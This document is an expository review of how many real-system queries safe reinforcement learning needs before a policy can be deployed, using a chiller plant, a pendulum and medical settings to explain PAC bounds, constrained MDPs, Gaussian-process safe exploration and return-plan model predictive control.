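# The cost of querying the real system before deploying a policy in safety-critical reinforcement learning

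## Queries of the real system and what they cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to control something by trying actions and observing what follows. Many of its best-known successes came in games and simulators, where a trial uses only computing time. In the real world, a bad trial can damage a power plant or a car, or harm a hospital patient, and the program may need thousands or millions of trials before anyone can trust what it has learned. For some systems, the potential harm from so many trials rules the method out.

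In an industrial cooling plant, chillers cool water, pumps move it and towers release the heat outdoors. A controller for such a plant might act once a minute. It reads the sensors (temperatures, flow rates, which machines are on), and these readings make up the *state*. It then adjusts the machines, for instance by lowering a chiller's target temperature, and that adjustment is the *action*. The *reward* is a number that scores each minute, in this case the electricity used with a minus sign in front, so that saving power raises the score. The *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state. The *real system* is the physical plant, as opposed to a simulator or a learned model of it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a real controller of this kind that ran the chiller plants of two sites, with 50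 measurements in the state, 12 settings in the action and a decision every five minutes.

An *episode* is one run of the system from a starting state to an end, after which a person or a machine resets it. For a robot arm, an episode may be one attempt to insert a plug. For the plant, a natural choice is one day, or 1,440 one-minute steps. The *horizon* is the number of steps that count towards the total reward. Many theorists set no fixed end and instead multiply the reward by another factor of γ at each later step, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number just below 1. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, explain this as a process that continues after each step with probability γ, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon for the plant's controller is about 100 minutes.

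Saving electricity is easy if the building may overheat. The standard way to rule that out is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which adds a second score, the cost. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Say the plant incurs a cost of 1 for every minute in which the water is too warm, and the owner tolerates five such minutes a day. The task is then:

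maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_r(π) and J_c(π) are its average reward and cost per episode, and d is the safety budget, in this case 5. The budget limits only the average cost, so a policy with no warm minutes on nine days and fifty on the tenth just meets it. It also doesn't limit cost during learning unless the designer adds that requirement. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many CMDP algorithms are safe only once they have converged, and may violate the constraint before then.

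A *model-based method* estimates how the system responds to actions and plans with that estimate. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest version, in which the program keeps a tally of outcomes. If it has lowered the chiller setting 50 times in a given state, and the water was in range a minute later 40 of those times, it estimates the probability as 40/50, or 0.8. An estimate from two trials is much less reliable than one from two thousand, and this *model uncertainty*, the part that comes from lack of data, shrinks only with more trials. A full tally needs entries for every combination of state and action, including dangerous ones, and the table grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Nobody fills such a table for 50 sensors, so practitioners fit a neural network or another statistical model that generalizes from one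 state to similar ones. This requires considerably fewer measurements, but the model is least reliable where nobody has tried anything.

### Four kinds of query

A *query* is one use of the real system to gain information, and *sample complexity* is the number of queries that suffice, or that a method needs at the least, for a stated accuracy and confidence. Researchers count quite different things as one query:

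| Kind of query | Simulator | Cooling plant | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen action in a chosen state | Yes, if the state is physically valid | Only in states the plant happens to reach | Only in the patient's present state |
| A whole episode | Yes, as often as wanted | Yes, under that day's weather | One course of treatment, with no reset |
| Probing several actions before taking one | Yes | Only in a model | Only in a model |
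| A test run of a finished policy | Yes | Yes, under supervision | In a clinical trial |

Much of the theory assumes the first kind of access, called a *generative model*, in which the learner names any state and any action and receives a sample of what happens next. Yin, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that this is hard to provide even in a simulator, because a program that picks positions and speeds for a robot's surroundings will often pick combinations in which solid objects overlap. On the plant, an engineer would have to produce a hot afternoon, a full building and a half-clogged chiller on demand. Yin's group therefore studied a weaker form, local access, in which the learner may return only to states it has already seen. A simulator can do this by saving and reloading a checkpoint. Plant operators can only approximate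 it by steering the plant back to roughly the same temperatures and waiting for similar weather. Nobody can return a patient to an earlier state, because the drug is in the body and the disease has moved on, and the next patient is no substitute because they are a different person.

The physical world offers online access, in which the learner starts where the system starts, chooses an action, and continues from the resulting state. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* that most algorithms work this way even in simulators that would allow more. Queries under online access are often counted in episodes. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts one episode as H single-step samples, where H is the horizon, but ignores this factor as unimportant for its theory. The factor is hard to ignore on a physical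 plant, where ten thousand one-minute steps take about a week and ten thousand one-day episodes take about 27 years.

Some safety methods probe several candidate actions and then take the one with the best outcome. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, object that this requires a generative model, that building one usually takes many samples from the physical system, and that unsafe actions during sampling can have serious consequences. A controller cannot probe actions this way on the plant itself, because trying the first action already carries it out. Luo and colleagues' controller compared about 100,000 candidate actions at each decision using a neural network's predictions, and applied only the best one to the plant.

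The last kind of query is a test of a policy that has stopped learning. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes starting in "shadow mode", in which the policy reads live sensor data and the operators log its decisions and compare them with the existing controller's. The policy then gets supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant. Shadow mode carries no risk because the policy controls nothing, but finding out how the plant responds to the policy's choices requires letting it act. Few medical projects get that far. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies that had learned policies from patient records and found a prospective human trial in three of them.

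### The price of one query

A real plant produces data only in real time, whereas a simulator can run faster. Luo and colleagues collected about 300 samples a day from the one plant they had at each site, while the facility manager expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. The review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) reports that most algorithms need millions of interactions. At 300 a day, collecting one million would take about nine years. The chiller controller used far less data, roughly 10,000 examples per month of operation. The order in which the chillers start up could change only every few weeks, and the team left it out of the experiment.

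Trials also wear out hardware and occupy staff. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a study of robots that learn on physical equipment, describes long sessions in which people must watch continuously, reset the scene and step in when something goes wrong. A controller that tries a poor setting also uses extra electricity until it corrects the mistake. Where the system is a person, Gazi and colleagues include burden and annoyance among the harms. A user who gets too many badly timed health prompts may delete the app, which also ends data collection from that user.

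The worst queries put the system in a state from which it cannot recover. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that exploration guarantees at the time tended to assume ergodicity, roughly that the system can always return to an earlier state. They added that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), most algorithms with formal performance guarantees still essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours.

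*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measured the effect in simulators, with mishaps such as an object falling off a table, a motor burning out, sand scattering and a box being taped shut before it is filled. In one task, a robot arm moved objects about a table top. As the targets came closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended beyond recovery rose from 10% to 95% for policies trained without resets, but stayed at zero for policies trained with them. The zero makes real-world training look easier than it is, because a real reset requires a person to pick up the object or a mechanic to fit a new motor.

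A simple account puts these items together:

expected cost = n × (c + p × h)

The expected cost of n queries is n(c + ph), where c is the running cost of one query (time, wear, staff, lost output), p is the probability that a query causes harm, and h is the size of the harm in the same currency. Suppose, with invented figures, that each query is a minute of experimenting that costs $2 to run, and that one query in 10,000 ruins a compressor worth $50,000. The expected cost is then $2 + $5 = $7 per query, or $70,000 for 10,000 queries. Of that, $50,000 comes from the rare loss of a compressor.

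The average does not show how likely any damage is. If each query goes well with probability 0.9999 and queries are independent, 10,000 in a row go well with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one harmful event is about 63%. The chance is about 10% for 1,000 queries and about 95% for 30,000. Shaik and Venkataraman use the same product to show that a system without resets is certain to get trapped eventually if the risk per step never falls below some fixed positive level. The chance of harm per query also depends on the unit to which the risk applies. If the 1 in 10,000 risk applies to each minute and a query is a day-long episode, a single query has a 13% chance of causing harm.

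The formula is crude because p is not constant and faults are not always independent. A learning controller tends to take its oddest actions early, when it has the least data, and a heat wave can cause several faults at once. Sometimes h also has no sensible price. An owner can budget for a compressor, but a hospital that regards one avoidable death as intolerable will base its decision on the 63%, not the $70,000.

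### From the 2019 list to the present

The best-known early statement of the problem is *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, by Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), then at Google Brain and DeepMind. They listed nine obstacles between research and working systems:

1. learning from fixed logs of an earlier controller
2. learning on the real system from limited samples
3. large, continuous ranges of states and actions
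4. safety constraints that the controller should never, or only rarely, violate
5. hidden variables and behaviour that drifts over time
6. vague, multiple or risk-sensitive goals
7. operators who want explanations
8. decisions in real time, at the pace of the system
9. delays in sensors, actuators or rewards

On the second item, they argued that researchers can train in one copy of a simulated environment and evaluate in another, but a real system has no training copy. The controller must therefore perform reasonably well and act safely the whole time it learns, so it explores little and its data cover only a small part of the possible states. Often only one instance exists, which rules out the usual practice of running hundreds of copies in parallel, and a single step can last from an hour to several months. They proposed evaluating a method by the smallest amount of data it needs to reach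 a set level of performance. Under the fourth item, they added that logs will rarely contain safety violations, so they provide little of the data a safety model needs.

Vignola and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, name two barriers, the number of interactions and safety during training. They argue that the two are linked because, while the dynamics remain uncertain, every interaction is exploration and may end in catastrophe. Gazi and colleagues, who write about systems that deal with people, pair the shortage of interaction with changes in the environment between deployments. The formula leaves out these changes, which make the results of earlier queries outdated. The chiller teams saw this in hardware, where sensors drifted and heat exchangers fouled, so the previous season's measurements described a slightly different plant.

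Shithil and Liu, writing in October 2026, argue that as n falls, unsafe interactions during training remain the central problem. Robots can now learn tasks that involve physical contact directly on hardware within a practical time, largely because they start from human demonstrations and reuse their data. Shithil and Liu's own system reduced unsafe events by 13% to 57% against earlier methods of the same family. A 57% reduction at the plant would lower the 63% chance to about 35%, which most owners would still not accept. Their diagnosis also fits robots better than medicine. A robot arm can repeat a plug insertion all day, but Frost and colleagues consider exploration on patients unjustifiable outside a formal trial, so even a small n is a serious obstacle in medicine.

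Researchers disagree about which part of the cost to reduce. One approach measures the system thoroughly before computing a policy, accepting a large n in return for a guarantee. Another starts from a *safe starting policy*, a cautious policy that operators already accept, and explores outward from it to keep p low throughout. *Offline learning* makes no new queries, so its policy is limited to what the existing records can support. Practice in a simulator moves the queries to a computer, where accidents do no harm, but leaves the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how the simulator and the real system respond to the same action. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action before it reaches the machine and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Working systems often combine these approaches. The chiller controller, for example, learned first from records and then from the live plant,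 and the building's own safety checks could change its commands before they reached the equipment.

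## Measuring everything first: how many queries a guarantee takes

The most direct way to earn trust in a policy is to measure the system until the model can support a proof, and only then hand over control. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys proofs of this kind. They usually state that, with probability at least 1−δ, the learned policy is within ε of the best possible one after a given number of queries. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

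A plant owner has good reasons to want this guarantee. A formula gives the number of queries, so the owner can calculate it in advance. The method needs no safe starting policy, no theory of how chillers behave and no assumption that similar states respond alike. Theorists have also proved, for the basic version of the problem, that no method with equally weak assumptions can use substantially fewer queries, so there is little point in waiting for a better algorithm. Steier adds that a hospital should not deploy a policy learned from its records until someone can certify, with a stated confidence, that it improves on current practice. The drawback of the method is that it requires a large number of queries.

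### The algorithm step by step

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many queries a guarantee takes for a CMDP with S states and A actions. They assume a generative model, so the learner can query any action in any state. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no discounted total exceeds 1/(1−γ).

The final policy must earn a reward within ε of the best policy that respects the budget d. Under *relaxed feasibility* it may exceed the budget by up to ε, so J_c(π) ≤ d + ε. Under *strict feasibility* it may not exceed the budget at all, so J_c(π) ≤ d. The *Slater constant*, ζ, is the margin by which the safest possible policy stays within the budget, or d minus the lowest achievable J_c. (Their paper writes the constraint as a second reward that must stay above a threshold. Turning it into a cost changes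 only the signs.)

Suppose a controller picks one of two modes at the start of each ten-minute run. Economy mode earns a reward of 10 but leaves the water too warm for an average of 6 minutes. Cautious mode earns no reward and leaves it too warm for an average of 4 minutes. If the budget is an average of 5 such minutes per run, ζ is 1, and the best policy picks each mode half the time, which gives an average reward of 5 and uses the whole budget.

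The algorithm has six steps:

1. **Measure.** The learner queries every state-action pair N times and fills the table of estimated probabilities from the tallies.
2. **Break ties.** It adds a tiny random amount to each reward in the model, so that every state has one clearly best action. Without this, a single extra sample could flip the computed policy, and the proof would fail.
3. **Shift the budget.** For strict feasibility, it plans against a slightly smaller budget, d − Δ with Δ = ε(1−γ)ζ/20, so that errors in the model don't push the real cost above d. For relaxed feasibility, it loosens the budget by 3ε/8.
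4. **Plan at a fixed price.** It puts a price λ on each unit of cost, starting at zero, and finds the policy with the highest reward minus λ times cost. This is an ordinary problem without constraints, and any standard solver can handle it.
5. **Adjust the price.** If the policy exceeds the shifted budget in the model, λ goes up. If the policy has room to spare, λ goes down. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat.
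6. **Mix.** After many rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture, which draws one of the computed policies at random for each run.

In the two-mode example, economy mode scores 10 − 6λ and cautious mode scores −4λ, so economy mode scores higher when λ is below 5 and cautious mode scores higher when λ is above 5. λ settles around 5, the solver alternates between the modes, and the resulting mixture is close to half and half. Every query happens in step 1. The later steps may take millions of rounds but use only computing time.

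### Where the factors come from

Under relaxed feasibility, the number of queries that suffices is, up to constants and logarithms,

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

The factor SA is the number of entries in the table. The best earlier bound for a model-based method had S²A, the factor needed to estimate every transition probability accurately. Vaswani and colleagues avoid the extra S because the model only has to predict the total reward and cost of the policies the algorithm considers, and many errors in individual probabilities barely affect those totals.

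The factor 1/ε² comes from averaging, since halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples. The horizon factor is H³, where H is 1/(1−γ). An error at one step affects the rest of the run, which can be worth as much as H, and there are about H steps at which to err. With N samples per pair, adding up these errors gives about H²/√N, which would require H⁴/ε² samples per pair. But a run can't be highly unpredictable at every step, because the variances of the steps add up to the variance of the total, which is at most about H². This lowers the error to H^1.5/√N and the requirement to H³/ε².

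The same bound applies to problems with no constraint at all. A constraint that tolerates small violations therefore adds nothing to the order of magnitude. Strict feasibility does:

SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

For example, if the measurements put cautious mode at 4.1 warm minutes instead of 4, a planner that must stay within 5 picks it in about 53% of runs, and the reward falls from 5 to 4.74. If the two modes are closer to the budget, at 5.1 and 4.9 warm minutes, ζ is 0.1 and the same error puts cautious mode at exactly 5. The planner then has to use it every time, and the reward falls from 5 to 0.

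For a small error ε′ in the cost, the loss of reward in this example is about Hε′/(4ζ). To keep the loss below ε, the learner must measure the cost to within roughly ε(1−γ)ζ. Substituting this finer accuracy for ε in the relaxed bound gives the strict bound. The same effect also appears in λ, the reward lost per unit of budget, which is 5 in the first version of the example and 50 in the second, so the safety margin Δ loses ten times as much reward in the second.

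Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for strict feasibility. They construct a family of systems in which the start leads to many branches, each ending in a choice of A actions. Every action keeps the system in a rewarding state with the same probability, except that one action in one branch may do so with a slightly higher probability. The best policy within the budget depends on whether that action exists. A learner can't tell whether an untested action is the exception, so it has to test every action in every branch often enough to detect a change of about ε(1−γ)ζ in the total cost.

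### 2 million queries against 200 million

Take a plant with 100 states, which is what two sensors provide if an engineer rounds each reading to one of ten levels. Let there be five actions, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and ζ = 1. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

relaxed: 500 × 1,000 × 4 = 2 million queries

strict: 500 × 100,000 × 4 = 200 million queries

At one query a minute, that is 3.8 years against 380. Other choices change the figures as follows:

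| Change to the example | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 million (3.8 years) | 200 million (380 years) |
| Twice the accuracy, ε = 0.25 | 8 million (15 years) | 800 million (1,500 years) |
| A third sensor, S = 1,000 | 20 million (38 years) | 2 billion (3,800 years) |
| A tighter budget, ζ = 0.1 | 2 million (3.8 years) | 20 billion (38,000 years) |
| A longer horizon, γ = 0.99, with ε = 5 and ζ = 10 | 20 million (38 years) | 2 billion (3,800 years) |

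The last row scales ε and ζ with the horizon, so they stay at 5% and 10% of the largest possible total. A horizon ten times as long then needs only ten times the queries, far fewer than the fifth power suggests. The ratio of strict to relaxed query counts becomes 1 divided by the square of the relative margin, which is 100 for a margin of 10% and 4 for a margin of 50%. Scaling can also make a bound's growth look too mild. An earlier strict bound, by Bai and colleagues, has only a second power of 1/(1−γ), but it expresses totals as fractions. Vaswani and colleagues convert it to their scale and get a sixth power.

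The queries also do damage. With the invented figures from the previous section, where one query in 10,000 ruins a compressor, 2 million queries ruin about 200 compressors and 200 million ruin about 20,000. The algorithm tries every action in every state, including actions no operator would choose, 4,000 times in the first case and 400,000 in the second. Strict feasibility protects the plant only after deployment. Measuring everything first is therefore unworkable on a physical plant, and it suits a test rig or a simulator, where failures do little harm and someone can set the state.

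None of these figures is a forecast for a particular plant. The upper bound covers every CMDP of the given size, and its proof uses large constants. The error term contains 72 times a logarithm, and the way the proof divides the permitted error contributes another factor of 64. At 95% confidence, these factors multiply the 2 million by more than 50,000. They reflect what is convenient to prove more than what a learner would need.

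The lower bound concerns the hardest systems of that size, in which one action in one branch differs from all the others and nothing indicates which one. Real plants are easier, since a chiller behaves much the same at 7.0 and 7.1 degrees. Steier notes that bounds tailored to an individual system can be much smaller when the best policy is well ahead of its rivals. Together, the two bounds establish how many queries a guarantee takes when the owner assumes nothing about the system, and how that number rises as the margin shrinks. An owner who wants to make fewer queries has to supply some knowledge of the system.

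Even 200 million queries guarantee only average performance. An owner who fears rare, very bad runs might prefer entropic risk, a criterion that weights bad totals exponentially more heavily than good ones. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) proves that, for this criterion, the worst-case number of queries must grow exponentially with the effective horizon. For the average, it grows only as a power of the horizon.

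### Ordinary episodes instead of chosen states

The figure of one query a minute assumes that operators can put the system in any state at will. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, February 2026) shows that a learner doesn't need this ability. Its algorithm runs ordinary episodes of H steps and needs about SAH³/ε² of them under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility.

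These rates correspond to the earlier ones but count episodes. In the example, with H = 10, they again come to 2 million and 200 million, but each episode lasts ten minutes, so the times are 38 and 3,800 years. The extra factor of ten comes from Liu and colleagues letting the system respond differently at each step of an episode, which requires H tables instead of one. Their strict rate is also the best possible in order of magnitude. Anyone with a generative model can use it to play out episodes, so an online algorithm that beat this rate would violate the lower bound for generative models.

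The learner plans with the data it has, runs an episode and adds the results to its counts. It recomputes the model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts a bonus from their cost. It therefore plans as if an untried action had zero cost. This fills the table efficiently, but in a real plant it could lead the learner to try dangerous actions.

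Liu and colleagues motivate their work with collisions and injured workers, and they call for safety throughout the learning process. Their theorems limit something weaker. The violation over K episodes is

max(0, Σ (J_c(π_k) − d))

where the sum runs over the episodes and π_k is the policy in episode k. Room to spare in one episode cancels an excess in another. With a budget of 5, a hundred episodes with ten warm minutes followed by a hundred with none count as zero violation. Liu and colleagues mention a stricter measure from earlier work by Efroni and colleagues, which adds up only the excesses, but their own theorems don't use it.

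The limit on the sum is also loose at the start. Its main term grows as √(SAH³K). In the example, each of the first 20,000 episodes could run five minutes over budget, the worst possible excess, and the total would still stay within that term. That is about 140 days of continuous operation with the water always too warm. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not rule out this case. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of the policies from all K episodes, including the earliest, so "zero violation" after deployment is also an average over which policy is drawn.

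### What can replace the table

Discounting suits tasks that end, but a chiller plant runs for years and its owner cares about the long-run average per minute. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, prove bounds of SAM/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SAM/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, where ε and ζ are now averages per step. M replaces the horizon. It is the expected number of steps before the system settles into the states it will keep visiting, plus the largest lasting advantage, in total reward or cost, of a good starting state over a bad one.

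With M = 10, ε = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, the example again needs 2 million and 200 million queries. If the plant takes a day to settle, M is at least 1,440, and the figures rise to 288 million and 28.8 billion. The bounds assume a technical condition on the variance, and the user must supply limits on both parts of M that hold for every deterministic policy. The matching lower bound is fully proved only for methods that sample all pairs equally often.

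The policy that Wei and colleagues return picks one of its component policies at random at the start and follows it forever. In the two-mode example, one plant would always run in economy mode, 20% over budget, and another would always run in cautious mode. The policy satisfies the constraint exactly, but only on average over the draw. That may suit an operator with a thousand small plants, but an owner with only one could be over budget permanently.

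Neither result removes the factor SA. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, replace it by assuming that rewards, costs and transition probabilities all depend linearly on m numbers, called features, that describe each state-action pair. The learner then samples only a core set of roughly m pairs, chosen to cover the range of the features, and infers the rest. The bounds are m²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for relaxed feasibility and m²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, and they don't depend on the number of states.

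For the small plant, this helps only with seven features or fewer, because the bounds have an extra factor of 1/(1−γ), which the three researchers suspect is an artefact of their proof. But a large plant with fifty sensors at ten levels each has 10^50 states, whereas fifty features give 100 million queries under relaxed feasibility and 10 billion under strict feasibility. At one query a minute, these would take 190 and 19,000 years, which is still far too long.

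The assumption also needs checking, because the features must be known beforehand and the linear relationship must hold. Steier warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence. He proposes testing this by fitting predictions to data from a random policy and checking whether the errors on fresh data grow with the horizon, but the owner of a real plant wants to avoid running a random policy on it.

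Steier describes the number of queries as generally a product of how well the data cover the system, how complex the system is, a power of the horizon, and 1/ε². The number of features can replace SA as the measure of complexity, as can several more abstract measures. Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a value and its uncertainty, rely on smoothness instead and have their own bounds.

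### "Nearly no additional" queries

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) seems to contradict the factor of 100. In reward-free learning, the learner first explores without a reward. It is then given a reward and a safety budget, and must produce a near-optimal policy that stays within the budget, without further queries. Huang and colleagues also set a budget for the exploration phase. With high probability, the policy's expected cost stays within that budget in every episode, so a low-cost episode cannot offset a high-cost one.

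They can promise this because they assume a safe baseline policy, whose expected cost is below the budget by a known margin κ. They state that a learner that starts with no information cannot achieve zero violation, since its first actions are guesses. They also argue that the assumption is realistic, because many engineering systems already have a controller that operators have verified as safe, even if it performs poorly.

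The algorithm runs only the baseline at first. It uses the resulting data to estimate every other policy's cost and to set an upper limit on the error of each estimate. A policy becomes available once its estimated cost plus its error limit is within the budget. The algorithm always runs the available policy with the largest error limit, because running that policy provides the most information, and it stops when that limit is small.

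A later user with a different budget might want a policy that never became available. Huang and colleagues handle such policies by mixing them with the baseline. A mixture that uses the baseline most of the time is itself available, so the algorithm has already made the prediction error for the mixture small. Their error bound is concave, so the unavailable policy's error is at most a fixed multiple of the mixture's. The learner therefore gets a usable prediction for a policy it has never run on its own.

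The number of episodes needed depends on what counts as a constant. Huang and colleagues scale totals to lie between 0 and 1, so the plant's accuracy becomes 0.05 and its Slater constant 0.1. Without any safety requirement, their bound is HS²A/ε², or 200 million episodes in the example. It has an extra factor of S compared with the bounds for a known reward, because the data must work for any reward chosen later.

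Safe exploration multiplies the bound by 1/Δ², where Δ is the Slater constant under another name, and adds a term that depends on κ. With Δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, the 200 million episodes become 40 billion. If the later budget differs from the one during exploration and leaves an equally small margin, the total reaches about 2 trillion. "Nearly no additional" is correct in the sense that the bound grows with S, A, H and 1/ε as it does without constraints. Huang and colleagues treat the safety margins as fixed numbers, whereas the strict bound of Vaswani and colleagues includes the margin explicitly. Under both results, a small margin means that many more samples are needed.

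The baseline does lower p, the chance in the earlier cost formula that a query causes harm, provided that the budget captures the harm in question. But the number of queries, n, is still far more than one plant can supply.

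## Exploring outward from a region known to be safe

The safe baseline of Huang and colleagues lowered the risk of each query, but their learner still had to fill a table in which data on one state could not be used to predict another. Other methods also start from a safe policy but assume that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Each measurement therefore reduces uncertainty about similar states and actions, so the learner can predict the result of a slightly bolder action before trying it. It tries the action only if the worst plausible result is acceptable, then updates its model and determines which other actions it may now try.

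Suppose the operators of the cooling plant want to raise the chiller's target temperature, which saves electricity but risks warm water. They have always used 7.0 °C, and the limit is five minutes of warm water a day. After some days of data, the model predicts 3 warm minutes at 7.3 °C, give or take 1, and 3.5 at 8.0 °C, give or take 3 (all figures are invented). The learner may try 7.3 °C, where the worst case is 4 minutes, but not 8.0 °C, where it is 6.5. If the data from 7.3 °C narrow the uncertainty at 8.0 °C to 1.2 minutes, the worst case there falls to 4.7, so the learner can tell that 8.0 °C is acceptable before running the plant at that temperature.

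If this works, it lowers both n and p in the earlier cost formula. The learner makes fewer queries because each one covers a neighbourhood, and each query is less likely to cause harm because the learner has checked it in advance.

### Confidence bands and information gain

The standard model for this purpose is the *Gaussian process*, which treats the unknown function as a random draw from a large family of mostly smooth curves. Each point z is a state together with an action, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. From the measurements so far, the Gaussian process computes a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every point. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

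These two numbers give a confidence band, μ(z) ± βσ(z). With a suitable β, the true function lies inside the band at every point at once, with probability at least 1−δ. Vignola and colleagues use

β = B + √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(m/δ)))

where m is the number of state variables, B limits how complicated the true function may be, and Γ is the information gain, explained below. (Whether anyone can know B in advance is a separate problem.) With B = 2, Γ = 10, two state variables and 95% confidence, β is about 7.4, which makes for a very wide band.

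Every function inside the band is a plausible model of the real system. A policy passes the worst-case check if its expected cost stays within the budget under all of them:

max over plausible f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

As data accumulate, the band narrows, fewer models remain plausible and more policies pass.

The number of queries this takes depends on how quickly the band narrows. Theorists measure that with the *maximum information gain*, the most that N measurements can reveal about the function:

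Γ_N = max ½ ln det(I + K/s²)

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and the maximum is over all choices of N points. For a function with variance 1 and noise with variance 0.1, the first measurement gains 1.20 units. A second gains 0.32 units at the same point, 0.65 at a nearby point with correlation 0.9, and another 1.20 at an unrelated point. If all points are unrelated, as in a table, the gain grows in proportion to the number of entries, and the factor SA reappears. Γ grows slowly if the function is smooth, because most new measurements are near old ones.

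The growth rate of Γ depends on the number of inputs. For the most common smooth kernel and D inputs, the known bound on Γ grows roughly as (ln N)^(D+1). For Luo and colleagues' chiller controller, with 62 inputs and 10,000 examples from a month of operation, this is about 10^61, far more information than 10,000 measurements could provide. The theory is therefore informative for a system with few inputs, such as a pendulum, but nearly uninformative for a large plant unless someone finds a few combinations of sensors that matter.

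### From single measurements to return plans

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) developed an early version of this approach for systems that should return to a target state, such as a pendulum that a motor holds upright. In the paper's pendulum example, the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum once it has tilted past a certain angle. A state is safe if the policy can return the pendulum to upright from it, and the starting policy needs to do this only from a small region around the upright position.

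To certify a larger region, they use a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a height, like a point on the side of a bowl with the target at the bottom. If every step from below a certain height takes the system lower, a system that starts below that height stays below it and ends at the target. Because the next state is uncertain, they require even the greatest plausible next height to be lower than the current one. Because a computer can't check infinitely many states, they check a grid of states and require a larger drop at each grid point, which ensures that the height also falls from the states in between.

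For example, if a state has height 0.50 and the grid requires an extra drop of 0.04, the height at the next step can be at most 0.46. The model predicts 0.42 ± 0.05, so the worst case is 0.47 and the state fails. If more data narrow the band to ± 0.02, the worst case becomes 0.44 and the state passes.

In each round, the learner computes the policy with the largest certified region. It then finds all state-action pairs that would keep the system inside that region and measures the one whose outcome is most uncertain. The action may be very different from what the policy would choose, as long as the policy can recover from the result. In a simulated pendulum test, the learner's initial physical model had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger, the controller performed far better than at the start, and the pendulum had never fallen.

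On a real system, most of the effort of taking 50 measurements goes into reaching the states where they are taken. The most uncertain pair may be at one edge of the region and the next one at the opposite edge. Berkenkamp's algorithm includes an instruction to drive the system to the chosen state, and the analysis of how well it explores implicitly assumes that this is always possible. *SAFE EXPLORATION VIA POLICY PRIORS* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a manual reset at every time step. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes it as access to a generative simulator, which rules out ordinary online learning. For the pendulum, somebody would have to set the right angle and speed before each measurement. If it takes half a day to bring the cooling plant to a requested combination of temperatures, 50 measurements take 25 days.

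The grid is the other obstacle, because in the 2017 theorem the number of measurements that suffices grows with the number of state-action pairs on the grid that the learner could ever certify. Two state variables at 100 levels each and 20 possible torques give 200,000 pairs, and each additional state variable at the same resolution multiplies that by 100. The simulated pendulum used only 50 measurements, partly because the practical version of the algorithm is less strict. It fixes β at 2, which protects each state separately instead of all states jointly, and it gives up the guarantee of full exploration. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that larger systems would need a grid with adaptive resolution.

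In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) avoid the jumps by planning from the system's current state. In *model predictive control*, a computer plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. Their controller plans two sequences that share their first action. One is meant to complete a task or take an informative measurement. The other must lead back to a safe region without breaking any limit along the way, even allowing for model uncertainty. Within that region, a simple backup controller can take over permanently.

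For a car, the safe region might be the middle of the lane at moderate speed. The controller may steer towards the edge of the lane to collect data on tyre grip, provided it has a return plan that starts with the same step as the exploratory plan. After that step, the rest of the return plan still works, so the controller can follow it if the next round of planning fails.

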